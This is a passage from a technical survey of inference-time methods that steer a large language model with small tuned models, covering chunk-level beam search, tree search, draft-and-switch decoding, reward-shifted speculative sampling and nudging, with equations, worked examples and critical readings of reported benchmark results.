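The method also needs the large model's logits, which companies often withhold. When Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3 in 2021, OpenAI's interface returned the 100 most probable tokens at each step. For GPT-3.5, the interface returned only five and could not continue a partly written answer, so the method could only steer answers one token long. Chunk-level beam search avoids both restrictions because it scores text the large model has already written.

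The remaining drawback is extra computation for every token. Two 7B models add about 20% to the arithmetic of a 70B model, but a simple implementation slows generation by more than that. In Mitchell and colleagues' tests on ELI5, Llama-2-70B generated 9.3 tokens per second by itself and 6.1 with a 7B pair. They recovered the lost speed with speculative decoding, in which the small tuned model drafts a block of tokens and the other two models each process the whole block in a single pass. The program keeps the draft up to the first token where the combined distribution would have chosen differently. With blocks of eight tokens, this generated the same text at 15.1 tokens per second. It works because the large model changes the small tuned model's choice at only a few places, such as the number in an answer about how many calories a cup of cauliflower contains.

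Xiao and colleagues ran the three models in parallel, and their system was up to 38 times faster than earlier public code for this kind of steering. However, all the models have to stay in memory while the system is in use. Distilling the summed logits into the large model removes this requirement, but it involves training the large model, which steering was meant to avoid.

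## Searching over the large model's own continuations

Zhou and colleagues introduced weak-to-strong search in 2024. The large model writes several versions of the next stretch of text, the pair of small models scores each one by its log-ratio, and the program drops the low-scoring versions before the large model continues. The method works without a shared vocabulary or access to the large model's probabilities.

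### Chunk-level beam search

The user sets three numbers. The beam width $W$ is how many partial responses the program keeps, $K$ is how many continuations the large model writes for each of them, and $L$ is the length of a continuation, or chunk, in tokens. The algorithm, chunk-level beam search, then runs as follows:

1. The program starts with $W$ copies of the prompt, each with an empty response.
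2. For each partial response, the large model samples $K$ chunks of $L$ tokens, which gives $WK$ candidates. A response that has already ended stays in the pool unchanged.
3. The small pair scores the whole of each candidate so far, $y'$, as $\log\pi_+(y'\mid x)-\log\pi_-(y'\mid x)$.
4. The program keeps the $W$ candidates with the highest scores. If any of them is unfinished, it goes back to step 2.
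5. When all $W$ responses have ended, the program outputs the one with the highest score.

Take one choice between two opening chunks, with $W=1$ and $K=2$:

| | Log probability, tuned ($\pi_+$) | Log probability, untuned ($\pi_-$) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk 1 | −12.0 | −13.5 | +1.5 |
| Chunk 2 | −9.0 | −8.6 | −0.4 |

The program keeps chunk 1 because the score measures only how much tuning changed each chunk's probability. Tuning made chunk 1 about 4.5 times more likely and chunk 2 about a third less likely. The tuned small model still gives chunk 2 about 20 times the probability of chunk 1, so ranking by that probability alone would have favoured chunk 2. More generally, such a ranking favours text that is easy for a small model to predict.

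The guidance strength $w$ has no effect here, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking. For the same reason, the reward's unknown scale, $\beta$, doesn't matter. The settings $W$, $K$ and $L$ control the strength instead, with more candidates and shorter chunks giving the small pair more influence. The score doesn't include the large model's probabilities either, but the search can select only text that the large model has sampled, which limits how far the output can move from that model's usual behaviour.

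Two older methods are special cases of this algorithm. With $W=1$, $K=N$ and no limit on $L$, it becomes best-of-N sampling, in which the large model writes $N$ complete responses and the program picks the one with the highest log-ratio. With $L=1$ and every token in the vocabulary as a candidate, it becomes token-level beam search. The large model then no longer restricts the candidates, so the score would need an explicit penalty for moving away from that model. Such a penalty requires the large model's probabilities, which is one reason Zhou and colleagues sample a limited number of chunks.

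Choosing between chunks can be more efficient than choosing between complete responses. Suppose a response has ten chunks, and each chunk the large model writes has a one-in-four chance of being good, whatever came before it. The best of four complete responses will contain 3.9 good chunks on average. Picking the best of four candidates for every chunk raises the average to 6.8 for the same number of generated tokens. This assumes that a good chunk scores higher than a bad one as soon as it is written.

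### Scoring a response before it is finished

People's preferences concern complete responses, so a half-written one has no reward yet, and the program needs an estimate of how it will turn out. The log-ratio provides one if tuning took the small model to the optimum of its KL-penalised objective. In that case, $\pi_+(y\mid x)=\pi_-(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$ for every complete response. Adding up both sides over all the responses that begin with $y'$, and dividing by $\pi_-(y'\mid x)$, gives

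$$\log\frac{\pi_+(y'\mid x)}{\pi_-(y'\mid x)}=\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y''\sim\pi_-(\cdot\mid x,y')}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y'y'')}{\beta}\right)\right]-\log Z(x),$$

where $y''$ is the rest of the response. The expectation looks ahead over all the ways of finishing the text and gives most weight to those with a high reward. The last term is the same for every candidate, so the running log-ratio ranks partial responses by their prospects.

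In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates future reward from a given point. Here it is $V^*(x,y')$, which is $\beta$ times the first term on the right. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the same relation one token at a time, in which $\beta$ times a token's log-ratio equals the reward for that token plus the change in $V^*$ it causes. Adding these up over a partial response leaves only the difference between its current value and its value at the start. Other search methods have to train a separate value function, which Zhou and colleagues argue can be as hard as tuning the large model.

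$V^*$ is the expected reward if the tuned small model finishes the response, minus a penalty for moving away from the untuned small model. In weak-to-strong search, however, the large model finishes the response. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not achieve $V^*$ and treat it as an approximation.

The earlier example with responses A and B shows how this search can go wrong. The large model opens with A half the time but seldom continues with c, even though tuning favoured only A followed by c. With $W=1$, $K=2$ and one-token chunks, the program keeps A whenever at least one of two samples is A, which happens 75% of the time. It produces A followed by c in 14% of cases, compared with 10% for the best of two complete responses. But it also raises the share of A followed by something else from 45% to 61%, although tuning had made that response less likely. The small pair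 scored A highly because c usually follows it in the tuned small model. A wider beam reduces the problem because it can keep B available until the large model has written what follows A.

### Steering with a 124-million-parameter pair

Zhou and colleagues first tested the method on two tasks, using automatic scorers in place of human judges. One task was to continue a film review positively, scored by a sentiment classifier. The other was to summarise a Reddit post, scored by a reward model. The reward model was trained on human comparisons of summaries and agreed with held-out human choices 73.6% of the time. In each task, the same scorer labelled the preference pairs used to tune the small model and graded the steered output, so these experiments test how well the search steers the large model toward a known reward, not whether that reward is a good one.

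The small pair consisted of two versions of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, one after SFT and one after DPO. The pair steered two larger GPT-2 models as well as Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, with $W=4$, $K=4$ and $L=5$ throughout. Best-of-N had the same budget of 16 candidates. Emulated fine-tuning could steer only the GPT-2 models, because the Llama models' vocabularies differ from GPT-2's.

On summaries, the search scored well above the other methods that leave the large model's weights alone and nearly matched direct tuning of the large models. All the large models except GPT-2 Large already summarised better than the tuned small model, so most of these cases are strictly weak-to-strong. On sentiment, the search came second to emulated fine-tuning wherever both could run. The researchers tried five guidance strengths for emulated fine-tuning and reported the best, $w=4$, but barely adjusted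 the search. They also suggest that swapping single words, such as "hate" for "love", is enough to change a review's sentiment, whereas improving a summary requires changing longer stretches of text.

Tests of different settings fit this explanation. With $WK$ fixed at 16, sentiment scores were highest at $W=1$ and $K=16$, where the program keeps one partial response and tries 16 continuations of it. Summaries were best at $W=8$ and $K=2$, where it keeps eight partial responses and tries two continuations of each. Short chunks worked best for sentiment and medium ones for summaries. The quality of a summary is probably harder to judge from its first few words, so committing to one early does more harm.

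More search doesn't always help, because a stronger search also finds more continuations that the small pair scores wrongly. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) reports that beam search on a token-level reward often ends up with near-identical candidates, and that adding beams doesn't always improve the text.

### Results on AlpacaEval 2.0

For general instruction-following, Zhou and colleagues used two public pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each consisting of an SFT model and its DPO version. On the length-controlled win rate, the tuned Zephyr model scores 13.2% and the tuned Tulu model 9.5%. The models they steered had already been through instruction tuning. The 7B and 8B models had a budget of 16 candidates and the others had four. Chunks were 30 tokens long, or 100 for GPT-3.5. The table compares the search with best-of-N at the same budget:

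| | Unguided | Best-of-N, Zephyr | Search, Zephyr | Best-of-N, Tulu | Search, Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 10.1% | 13.1% | 13.7% | 11.6% | 13.2% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 16.2% | 17.6% | 19.1% | 16.7% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 25.4% | 27.2% | 22.4% | 26.0% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4% | 36.6% | 37.9% | 36.0% | 39.1% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.0% | 19.6% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 19.8% |

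Nine of the ten combinations are strictly weak-to-strong; in the tenth, the Zephyr guide outscores Llama-2-7B-chat. The search improved the large model every time, by 3.6 points on average. Best-of-N, where the small pair chooses among complete answers instead of chunk by chunk, achieved about half that gain. With 805 prompts, a difference of one or two points between the methods in a single comparison could be chance, but the search beat best-of-N in all ten.

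Emulated fine-tuning could steer only the two Llama-2 models here, and it hardly helped. Even at the best steering strength, using the Zephyr pair slightly lowered both models' win rates, and using the Tulu pair left them almost unchanged. Zhou and colleagues also scored the responses with two reward models, which mostly gave the search higher scores, though both scored emulated fine-tuning higher when the Tulu pair guided Llama-2-70B-chat.

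The search itself might have produced the gains, whatever the guide. Zhou and colleagues ran beam search on the large models' own probabilities, without the small pair. Llama-3-70B-Instruct rose by only half a point, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell by one. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), a later method that uses a small safety-tuned model to guide a beam search, includes a more direct test. With the same small model before safety tuning as the guide, Llama-3.1-8B still refused many more harmful requests than without search. The search and the guide's tuning each contributed roughly half of the improvement. The two methods score text differently, so the proportions may differ for weak-to-strong search, but the comparison suggests that running it with an irrelevant pair would be a useful control.

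The size of the guide's own improvement also doesn't predict how much it helps the larger model. DPO raised the Zephyr model's length-controlled win rate by 5.7 points and the Tulu model's by only 0.4, yet the Tulu pair improved Llama-3-70B-Instruct more. GPT-4 produced the preference labels used to train both guides, and the benchmark's judge is a closely related model, so some of the gain may come from the guides and the judge favoring the same kinds of answers.

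### Replacing the beam with a search tree

Beam search discards a partial response for good, so a poor early score can eliminate what would have become the best answer. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *W2S-AlignTree*, use Monte Carlo tree search instead, a technique best known from programs that play Go. Every chunk the large model writes becomes a node in a tree that starts at the prompt, and the program can return to any unfinished branch. It repeats four steps:

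1. **Selection.** Starting from the prompt, the program moves to the child node with the highest selection score, and repeats this until it reaches a node without children.
2. **Expansion.** The large model writes $K$ new chunks there, each beginning with a different token from among its most probable ones.
3. **Evaluation.** The small pair scores each new partial response by its running log-ratio.
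4. **Backup.** The program updates the value of every earlier node on the path to the highest log-ratio found below it.

After a fixed number of rounds, it gathers complete responses from the most promising branches and outputs the one with the highest log-ratio. The selection score of a node $s$ is

$$R(s)+c\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(\text{parent})}}{1+N(s)}\,\big(1+\eta H(s)\big).$$

$R(s)$ is the node's value from the backup step, and $N$ counts visits. $P(s)$ is the geometric mean of the large model's probabilities for the chunk's tokens. $H(s)$ is the entropy of the large model's next-token distribution, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. The constants $c$ and $\eta$ control how much the program explores. The second term is a bonus for rarely visited chunks to which the large model assigns high probability, and higher entropy increases this bonus.

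Suppose a node has had nine visits, and $c=1.5$ and $\eta=0.3$. Its first child has a value of 1.5, eight visits, $P=0.5$ and $H=0.5$. Its second child has a value of 0.7, one visit, $P=0.4$ and $H=2$. The scores are 1.79 and 2.14, so the program explores the second child. Without the entropy factor, the scores would be 1.75 and 1.60, and the program would explore the first child instead.

Game-playing programs usually back up an average, because the opponent also chooses moves. Here the search has to find only one good response, so Ding and colleagues back up the maximum. When they backed up the children's average instead, Llama-3-8B's summaries scored 1.46, below the model's score without guidance. Removing the entropy factor had a smaller effect, at least for that model, lowering the score from 2.18 to 2.12.

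They repeated the sentiment and summary experiments with their own GPT-2 pair, whose tuned member scored 4.09 on sentiment and 0.12 on summaries. These are some of the results on the automatic scorers' scales:

| | Unguided | Best-of-N | Beam search | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, sentiment | 2.25 | 3.98 | 4.53 | 4.78 |
| Llama-3-8B, summaries | 1.57 | 1.43 | 1.89 | 2.19 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, summaries | 2.14 | 1.81 | 1.33 | 2.78 |
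| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, summaries | 1.56 | 1.95 | 2.08 | 2.02 |

In the headline result, Llama-3-8B scored 2.19 with tree search and 1.89 with chunk-level beam search. The unguided model scored 1.57, so beam search had already achieved about half of the improvement. Tree search scored highest in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task. On sentiment it also came close to direct DPO of the large model, which was ahead in four of five cases, usually by a small margin. Beam search made Llama-2-7B-chat's summaries considerably worse than they were without guidance.

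The comparison favours tree search, Ding and colleagues' own method, because they reported its best result from several settings (three for sentiment and up to nine for summaries), while beam search ran with the same settings everywhere. They also don't show that the two methods used equal amounts of computation. Some of tree search's advantage may therefore come from tuning the settings or searching longer.

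In the instruction-following tests, the small pair was Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, and two reward models scored the answers of eight larger models. Tree search scored highest in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Beam search scored highest in the other four, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on both reward models. A very weak pair can make a good model worse. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the highest score of the eight before guidance, but tree search with a smaller pair, at half a billion parameters, lowered its score from 1.45 to 1.14 on one reward model and slightly on the other.

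*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) uses a method between fixed-width beam search and tree search. It keeps the beam but varies its width between blocks of text, on the grounds that search effort need not be the same throughout a response.

### Cost, vocabularies and access

Search takes much more computation per response than adding logits. In chunk-level beam search, the large model writes about $WK$ tokens for every token of a single response, the same as best-of-N with $N=WK$, and the two small models have to score all of them. For a 70B model with a 7B pair and four candidates, this takes about 4.8 times the arithmetic of plain generation, compared with 1.2 times for adding logits. For an 8B model with the same pair and 16 candidates, it takes about 44 times, and nearly two-thirds of that is scoring. The delay increases less than the arithmetic, because the large model can write the candidates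 in parallel and the small models can score a whole chunk in one pass. *ALIGNBEAM* reports taking about twice as long as plain generation with one beam and five times as long with three beams and a judge model. The faster version achieves about 80% of the safety gain.

Tree search is harder to run in parallel because each round depends on the last. A round adds at most one level to the tree, so a 50-token review with one-token chunks needs at least 50 rounds before any branch is complete, whereas beam search with five-token chunks needs ten. Ding and colleagues estimate that each round takes one pass through the large model plus $K$ evaluations by the small one. This underestimates the computation when chunks are longer than one token, because the large model has to run once for every token it generates.

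Chunk-level search takes extra computation, but it works even when the large model's vocabulary differs from the small models'. The program converts each candidate to text and then retokenizes it for the small models. Only the two small models have to share a vocabulary, because the score compares only their probabilities.

For the same reason, the large model can be a black box that returns text without any probabilities. Its interface must accept a partly written response and continue it, as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's did. Such an interface keeps nothing between calls, so the servers process the prompt and the response again for every chunk. Zhou and colleagues therefore raised the chunk length to 100 tokens for that model. Ding and colleagues' tree search can't use a model that returns only text, because its selection score uses the large model's token probabilities.

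If an interface returns only finished answers, best-of-N is the one version of the method that works. With gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, best-of-4 using the Zephyr pair gained 3.6 points, nearly as much as the 4.1 points gained by the full search.

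## Letting the small model write or correct only some tokens

Adding logits means running the small models at every token, and search means using them to score every candidate. Other methods save some of this work by dividing the writing between a small and a large model. In most, the large model writes the bulk of the response, and the small model writes only the opening or selected tokens. Most also use the tuned small model ($\pi_+$) without subtracting the untuned one ($\pi_-$), so they don't approximate the tilted distribution. The small model can also introduce mistakes in the tokens it writes.

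### Drafting the opening

Song, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun is Half Done*, have a small tuned model begin the response and a large untuned model finish it. They call this weak-to-strong decoding, and it takes four steps:

1. The small model drafts up to 512 tokens.
2. The large model processes the draft in one pass, which gives the probability it would have assigned to each token.
3. The program takes the geometric mean of these probabilities over a sliding window of six tokens.
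4. At the first point where the mean reaches 0.8, the program cuts off the draft and the large model continues from there.

Five tokens at 0.9 and one at 0.5 have a geometric mean of 0.82, so the large model takes over. If the last token is at 0.4 instead, the mean is 0.79 and the program keeps more of the draft. The window prevents a single predictable token, such as the second half of a word, from triggering the switch.

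The method assumes that an untuned model has trouble starting a good response but can easily continue one. To test this, Song and colleagues took over 700 prompts, each with a good response, and kept the first 100 tokens of that response. They had large untuned models write nine other openings for each prompt. The good opening ranked only around the middle of the ten by the models' perplexity, but responses that continued from it earned high rewards. The perplexity of the next 50 tokens also fell as the models were given more of a good response, most steeply at the beginning.

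This evidence is weaker than it looks. The reward model that scored the openings had also selected the good responses. Perplexity also tends to fall over the course of any coherent text, because each token adds context, and the experiment includes no comparison with ordinary responses.

For the main tests, Song and colleagues used DPO to tune Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 31,398 prompts about general helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They named the result Pilot-3B. The table shows three untuned large models alone and with Pilot-3B's openings, on AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled win rate), GSM8K (arithmetic) and HumanEval (164 programming tasks):

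| | AlpacaEval, alone | AlpacaEval, with draft | GSM8K, alone | GSM8K, with draft | HumanEval, alone | HumanEval, with draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 2.5% | 20.1% | 82.2% | 82.2% | 54.3% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.5% | 23.7% | 82.3% | 82.5% | 51.8% | 53.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 3.3% | 23.3% | 82.6% | 85.5% | 62.8% | 65.9% |

The next best method on AlpacaEval was a carefully written prompt with example answers, which reached only 8% to 10%. But these large models start from around 3% because they haven't been tuned to follow instructions, so Pilot-3B almost certainly scored higher than they did, and the cases are not strictly weak-to-strong. AlpacaEval scores also rose when a stricter switch rule left more of the response to Pilot-3B, so some of the gain comes directly from text that Pilot-3B wrote. Its preferences also came partly from larger models, since the training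 pairs included responses from instruction-tuned models with 27 and 70 billion parameters.

DPO lowered Pilot-3B's own math and programming scores, but the openings it wrote did not lower the large models' scores. The improvements on HumanEval were two to five problems. The GSM8K prompts already contained four worked examples, so the large models needed a demonstration less.

The switch rule checks whether the draft is predictable to the large model, not whether that model can finish the task. This is a problem when the model that takes over is the less capable one. Alone, Gemma-2-2B solves 33.6% of GSM8K problems and Pilot-3B solves 77.3%, but together they solve only 39.1%. The switch usually comes early on mathematics, so Gemma-2-2B does most of the reasoning.

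On AlpacaEval the switch comes later. In a sample of 100 responses by Llama-3-70B, 57 switched partway through a detailed answer, such as a structured list, and 33 switched while the draft was still analysing the question. This suggests the draft mainly sets a style and structure for the large model to continue. The method adds almost no delay. Song and colleagues measured 0.84 to 1.03 times the usual time per token, although on only 20 prompts.

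### Drafting every token and rejecting some

The speculative decoding that Mitchell and colleagues used to recover lost speed usually involves only two models, a small one with probabilities $q$ that writes the draft and the large one that checks it. In this standard form, known as speculative sampling, the program accepts each drafted token in turn with probability

$$\min\left(1,\frac{\pi_L}{q}\right).$$

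At the first rejection, the method discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token with probability proportional to $\max(0,\pi_L-q)$. Rejection corrects for tokens the small model proposes too often, and replacement corrects for those it proposes too rarely, so the output follows the large model's distribution exactly.

If the small model is tuned, this rule undoes the effect of the tuning and discards most of the draft. In *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), tuning a 125-million-parameter draft model on preferences cut the share of its tokens that OPT-6.7B accepted from 33% to 8%. With a 350-million-parameter draft model and OPT-13B, the share fell from 42% to 13%.

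Their method keeps $\pi_+$ as the draft model but accepts each token with probability

$$\min\left(1,\frac{\pi_L}{\pi_-}\right)$$

and draws replacements in proportion to $\max\big(0,\pi_+(\pi_L/\pi_--1)\big)$. The test now compares the large model with the small one as it was before tuning, so a token no longer risks rejection just because tuning made it more likely. The three-token example from the discussion of adding logits shows the effect:

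| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large ($\pi_L$) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Small, untuned ($\pi_-$) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Small, tuned ($\pi_+$), the draft | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Output, ordinary rule | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Output, changed rule | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| Adding logits, $w=1$ | 0.208 | 0.625 | 0.167 |

Li and colleagues claim to prove that the changed rule samples from the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, which for a small pair means the tilted distribution at $w=1$. The example shows that this is not true in general. The proof assumes that the products $\pi_L\pi_+/\pi_-$ sum to one, but here they sum to 1.2, and the output distribution moves toward the target without reaching it. They also describe the method as needing only a draft model and a target model, but the acceptance rule uses $\pi_-$, so the untuned small model has to run too.

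They tested the method on prompts from the Helpful-Harmless dialogues and scored the responses with a 7B reward model trained on the same data. Each cell gives the average reward and the seconds per response:

| | Large model alone | Best-of-N | Ordinary speculative sampling | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.63 (6.5 s) | 6.37 (58.0 s) | 5.74 (7.6 s) | 6.14 (10.7 s) |
| OPT-6.7B | 3.21 (5.5 s) | 3.28 (22.7 s) | 2.00 (3.1 s) | 3.88 (7.8 s) |
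| OPT-13B | 3.13 (9.5 s) | 3.49 (69.4 s) | 3.85 (14.9 s) | 4.06 (13.6 s) |

The method reportedly runs 2.9 to 5.4 times faster than best-of-N with five or ten candidates, but it takes 40% to 65% longer than plain generation. The large model still ran 86 to 115 times for 128 tokens, so drafting saved few of its passes.

The rewards are also hard to trust. Ordinary speculative sampling should produce the same distribution as the large model alone, and so about the same average reward, but its average was 1.21 lower than the large model's with OPT-6.7B and 0.72 higher with OPT-13B. The changed rule's gains over the large model were 0.51 to 0.93 in a single run, so noise or an implementation fault could be as large as the effect.

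Li and colleagues acknowledge that their theory needs a well-aligned draft model and that this is difficult to verify. Their own draft models may not have met this condition. DPO lowered the reward of both OPT draft models compared with SFT, and the half-billion-parameter draft model for Llama-3-8B scored best before any tuning. They also got their best results by raising $\pi_+$ to a power below 0.5 in the replacement formula, although the theory prescribes a power of 1.

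They also report that Llama-3-8B scores 6.14 with their method, compared with 4.85 for a public version of the same model trained with DPO and 5.62 for one trained with RL. The untuned model scores 5.63, higher than both trained versions, so they are weak baselines on this test.

### Inserting words where the large model is uncertain

*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) uses the large model's uncertainty to decide when the small model writes. The large untuned model writes until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold, which is 0.4 for Llama-2 and 0.3 for Gemma-2 and OLMo. The small tuned model then adds one word, and the large model resumes. If the small model would end the response within the next few tokens, the program uses that ending. Because the models exchange whole words, they can have different vocabularies.

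To find out where tuning matters, Fei and colleagues had large tuned models answer questions and compared each token with the untuned model's predictions. They called a position alignment-related if the tuned model's first choice was not among the untuned model's top three. The untuned model gave its own first choice a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of all positions, but these included over 80% of the alignment-related ones. At alignment-related positions, the smallest tuned model in the family had the large tuned model's first choice among its own top three 38% to 88% of the time, depending on the family and the task.

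The next table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, without worked examples in the prompt:

| | Large, untuned | Small, tuned | Large, nudged | Large, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8% | 42.5% | 57.9% | 56.7% |
| Gemma-2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4% | 55.7% | 70.3% | 74.4% |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9% | 31.3% | 40.8% | 39.2% |

In Nudging, the small model supplied about 10% of the tokens, or 5% with Gemma-2. Nudging scored 5 to 10 points higher than proxy-tuning on a smaller sample. It increased generation time by about 15%.

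Much of this improvement probably comes from getting the large model to answer properly at all. Gemma-2-27B solved only 6.7% of GSM8K problems alone and 74.6% with nudging. In Song and colleagues' tests, the same untuned model solved 82.6% when the prompt included four worked examples, so it clearly had the ability already and nudging elicited it. The same thing happened in a strictly weak-to-strong case, on a task that requires joining the last letters of several words. Gemma-2-27B scored 6.7% alone and the tuned 2B model scored 4.7%, but together they reached 86.0%.

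The small model mostly supplies openings, list numbers and transitions such as "So, let's", while the large model writes most of the facts and calculations. Leaving the large model's weights unchanged can also avoid errors that tuning introduces. When asked whether a coin is still heads up after several people have either flipped it or left it alone, the tuned large models tended to answer that the chance was 50%. The tuned Gemma-2-27B got 11.3% of these questions right, compared with 42.7% for the model nudged by the small one.

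Fei and colleagues conclude that a small tuned model is enough, because larger nudging models from the Gemma-2 family hardly improved results. Their tests with other families suggest the choice of small model matters. Gemma-2-27B solved 65.3% of GSM8K problems when nudged by Llama-2-7B-chat, but only 43.3% when nudged by OLMo-7B. For open-ended requests, a prompt with three worked examples did about as well as nudging, and slightly better for Llama-2 and Gemma-2.

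### When more intervention means worse results

*To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) tested nudging on six benchmarks with nine pairs of newer models. The guides had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and the large models had 8 or 9 billion. On a sample of 100 GSM8K problems, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 11% to 59% with a Gemma guide, but only to 27% with a Qwen guide.

The pairs that needed the most intervention tended to score worst, and this correlation was statistically significant on three of the six benchmarks. Scores generally began to suffer when the guide supplied more than about 20% of the tokens. Gan and colleagues suggest that a poor suggestion makes the following text harder to predict, which triggers more suggestions. They found that the overlap between the two models' likely tokens did not predict the score, which ruled out one simple alternative explanation. But the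 same few guides appear in several pairs, so the correlation may mostly show that the Qwen model was a poor guide.

Rejecting all guidance beyond 15% of tokens worsened the results of all four pairs tested on GSM8K. Even Llama-3.2-1B with Gemma-2-9B, which needed guidance for only about 10% of tokens on average, fell from 67% to 58%. A high intervention rate is therefore more useful as a sign that a pair may work poorly than as something to reduce.

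Their own method, BlendIn, keeps nudging's trigger at a threshold of 0.4 but mixes the two models' probabilities instead of simply taking the guide's word:

$$P=\alpha\,\pi_++(1-\alpha)\,\pi_L,\qquad \alpha\approx\frac{\hat p_+}{\hat p_++\hat p_L}$$

Here $\hat p_+$ and $\hat p_L$ are the probabilities that each model gives its own top token. A small bonus raises $\alpha$ if the large model also gives the guide's top token some probability. The program then picks the most probable token in the mixture.

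The full test sets show little difference between the two methods. Scores are percentages, with nudging first and BlendIn second:

| Guide and large model | GSM8K, tokens guided | GSM8K, score | TruthfulQA, tokens guided | TruthfulQA, score | XSTest, tokens guided | XSTest, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 29 / 29 | 32% | 46 / 47 | 35% | 52 / 54 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-9B | 24% | 50 / 50 | 31% | 44 / 44 | 35% | 47 / 48 |
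| Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-2-9B | 10% | 59 / 59 | 17% | 48 / 48 | 23% | 90 / 90 |

All the differences are within the margin of error, which may be because BlendIn often makes the same choice as nudging. Under the formula, if each model gives the other's top token almost no probability, the mixture picks the guide's token whenever $\hat p_+$ exceeds $\hat p_L$. This will often happen, since the rule applies only when $\hat p_L$ is below 0.4.

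The largest reported improvement, 50%, comes from 100 prompts sampled from the XSTest safety set, where the Llama guide and Gemma-2-9B went from 10% to 15%. The same pair scores 90% on the full set. That gap is too large to be chance, so the two tests must have used different scoring, and the 50% figure deserves little weight.

### Using the guide's confidence instead

All of these triggers depend on the large model's probabilities. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, consider the guide's confidence instead. They work with MARA, an earlier method in which a guide network of only 4 million parameters takes the large model's internal state as input and accepts or rejects each candidate token. MARA uses the guide at every step, although for most tokens the guide assigns nearly equal probabilities to accepting and rejecting.

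TUSA gives each candidate token a score of $C\times S$. The confidence $C$ is $\log 2$ minus the entropy of the guide's accept-or-reject decision. With natural logarithms, a 90–10 split gives $C=0.37$ and a 55–45 split gives only 0.005. $S$ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for words that occur in fewer documents, so the program rarely consults the guide about words like "the". If the score reaches a set multiple of the recent average, the guide may reject the token, and the program then moves on to the large model's next candidate. Otherwise, the program keeps the large model's token.

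This rule is less strict than the paper's title suggests. Its threshold follows the recent average, so it falls when the guide is unsure for a long stretch, and tokens that merely stand out from their neighbours can still trigger the rule.

TUSA skips about half of the steps. Zhu and colleagues compared it with MARA on three Mistral-7B models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, using automatic judges for helpfulness and harmlessness. Averaged over the five models, TUSA's overall win rate exceeded its loss rate by 6.9 percentage points on the safety benchmark SafeRLHF, and by 4.2 and 3.4 points on two others, BeaverTails and HarmfulQA. On two general benchmarks, the difference was about 5 points.

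On the safety benchmarks, the overall score roughly averages helpfulness and harmlessness, which hides a trade-off between them. The largest lead, 15.6 points for the oldest Mistral model on SafeRLHF, combines a 36.2-point gain in helpfulness with a 5.5-point loss in harmlessness. TUSA's answers were less harmless than MARA's in eight of nine comparisons for the Mistral models, but more harmless in five of six for the Llama models. Skipping uncertain advice can therefore remove some of the protection that the guide was meant to provide, though the effect depends on the large model.

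### Early tokens or uncertain tokens

Song and colleagues place the important difference between tuned and untuned models at the start of a response, while Fei and colleagues place it wherever the untuned model is uncertain. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, provide a direct comparison. Their guide is a value model, which predicts the reward of a partial response. At selected steps, the program multiplies the probabilities of the large model's top ten tokens by $e^{V}$, where $V$ is the value model's prediction for the text with that token added. They tried several ways of selecting the steps:

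- the first tokens of the response
- random tokens
- tokens where the large model's attention reaches far back in the text
- tokens where the entropy of its next-token distribution is high

The entropy rule worked best on both harmful requests and ordinary instructions, with both models tested, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B. Steering only the first tokens was competitive on harmful requests when few tokens were steered, presumably because the opening largely determines whether the model refuses. On ordinary instructions, the benefit of this approach levelled off quickly, and then it made the responses worse. Differences other than refusal seem to be spread over points throughout the response where the model is uncertain.

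An entropy threshold of about 1.0 consistently worked best. With natural logarithms, that is roughly the uncertainty of an even choice among three tokens. The best results came from steering between 20% and 80% of tokens. Untuned models were more uncertain when answering harmful requests, so the same threshold led to more steering on those requests.

These rates are much higher than nudging's 5% to 10%. But Hu and colleagues only reweight tokens that are already likely under the large model, whereas nudging inserts the small model's word, so the 20% warning level from Gan and colleagues doesn't apply here. The entropy rule can also trigger an intervention where nudging's rule does not. If the top token has a probability of 0.6 and the rest is spread evenly over 40 tokens, the entropy is 2.1, but the top probability is well above nudging's threshold.

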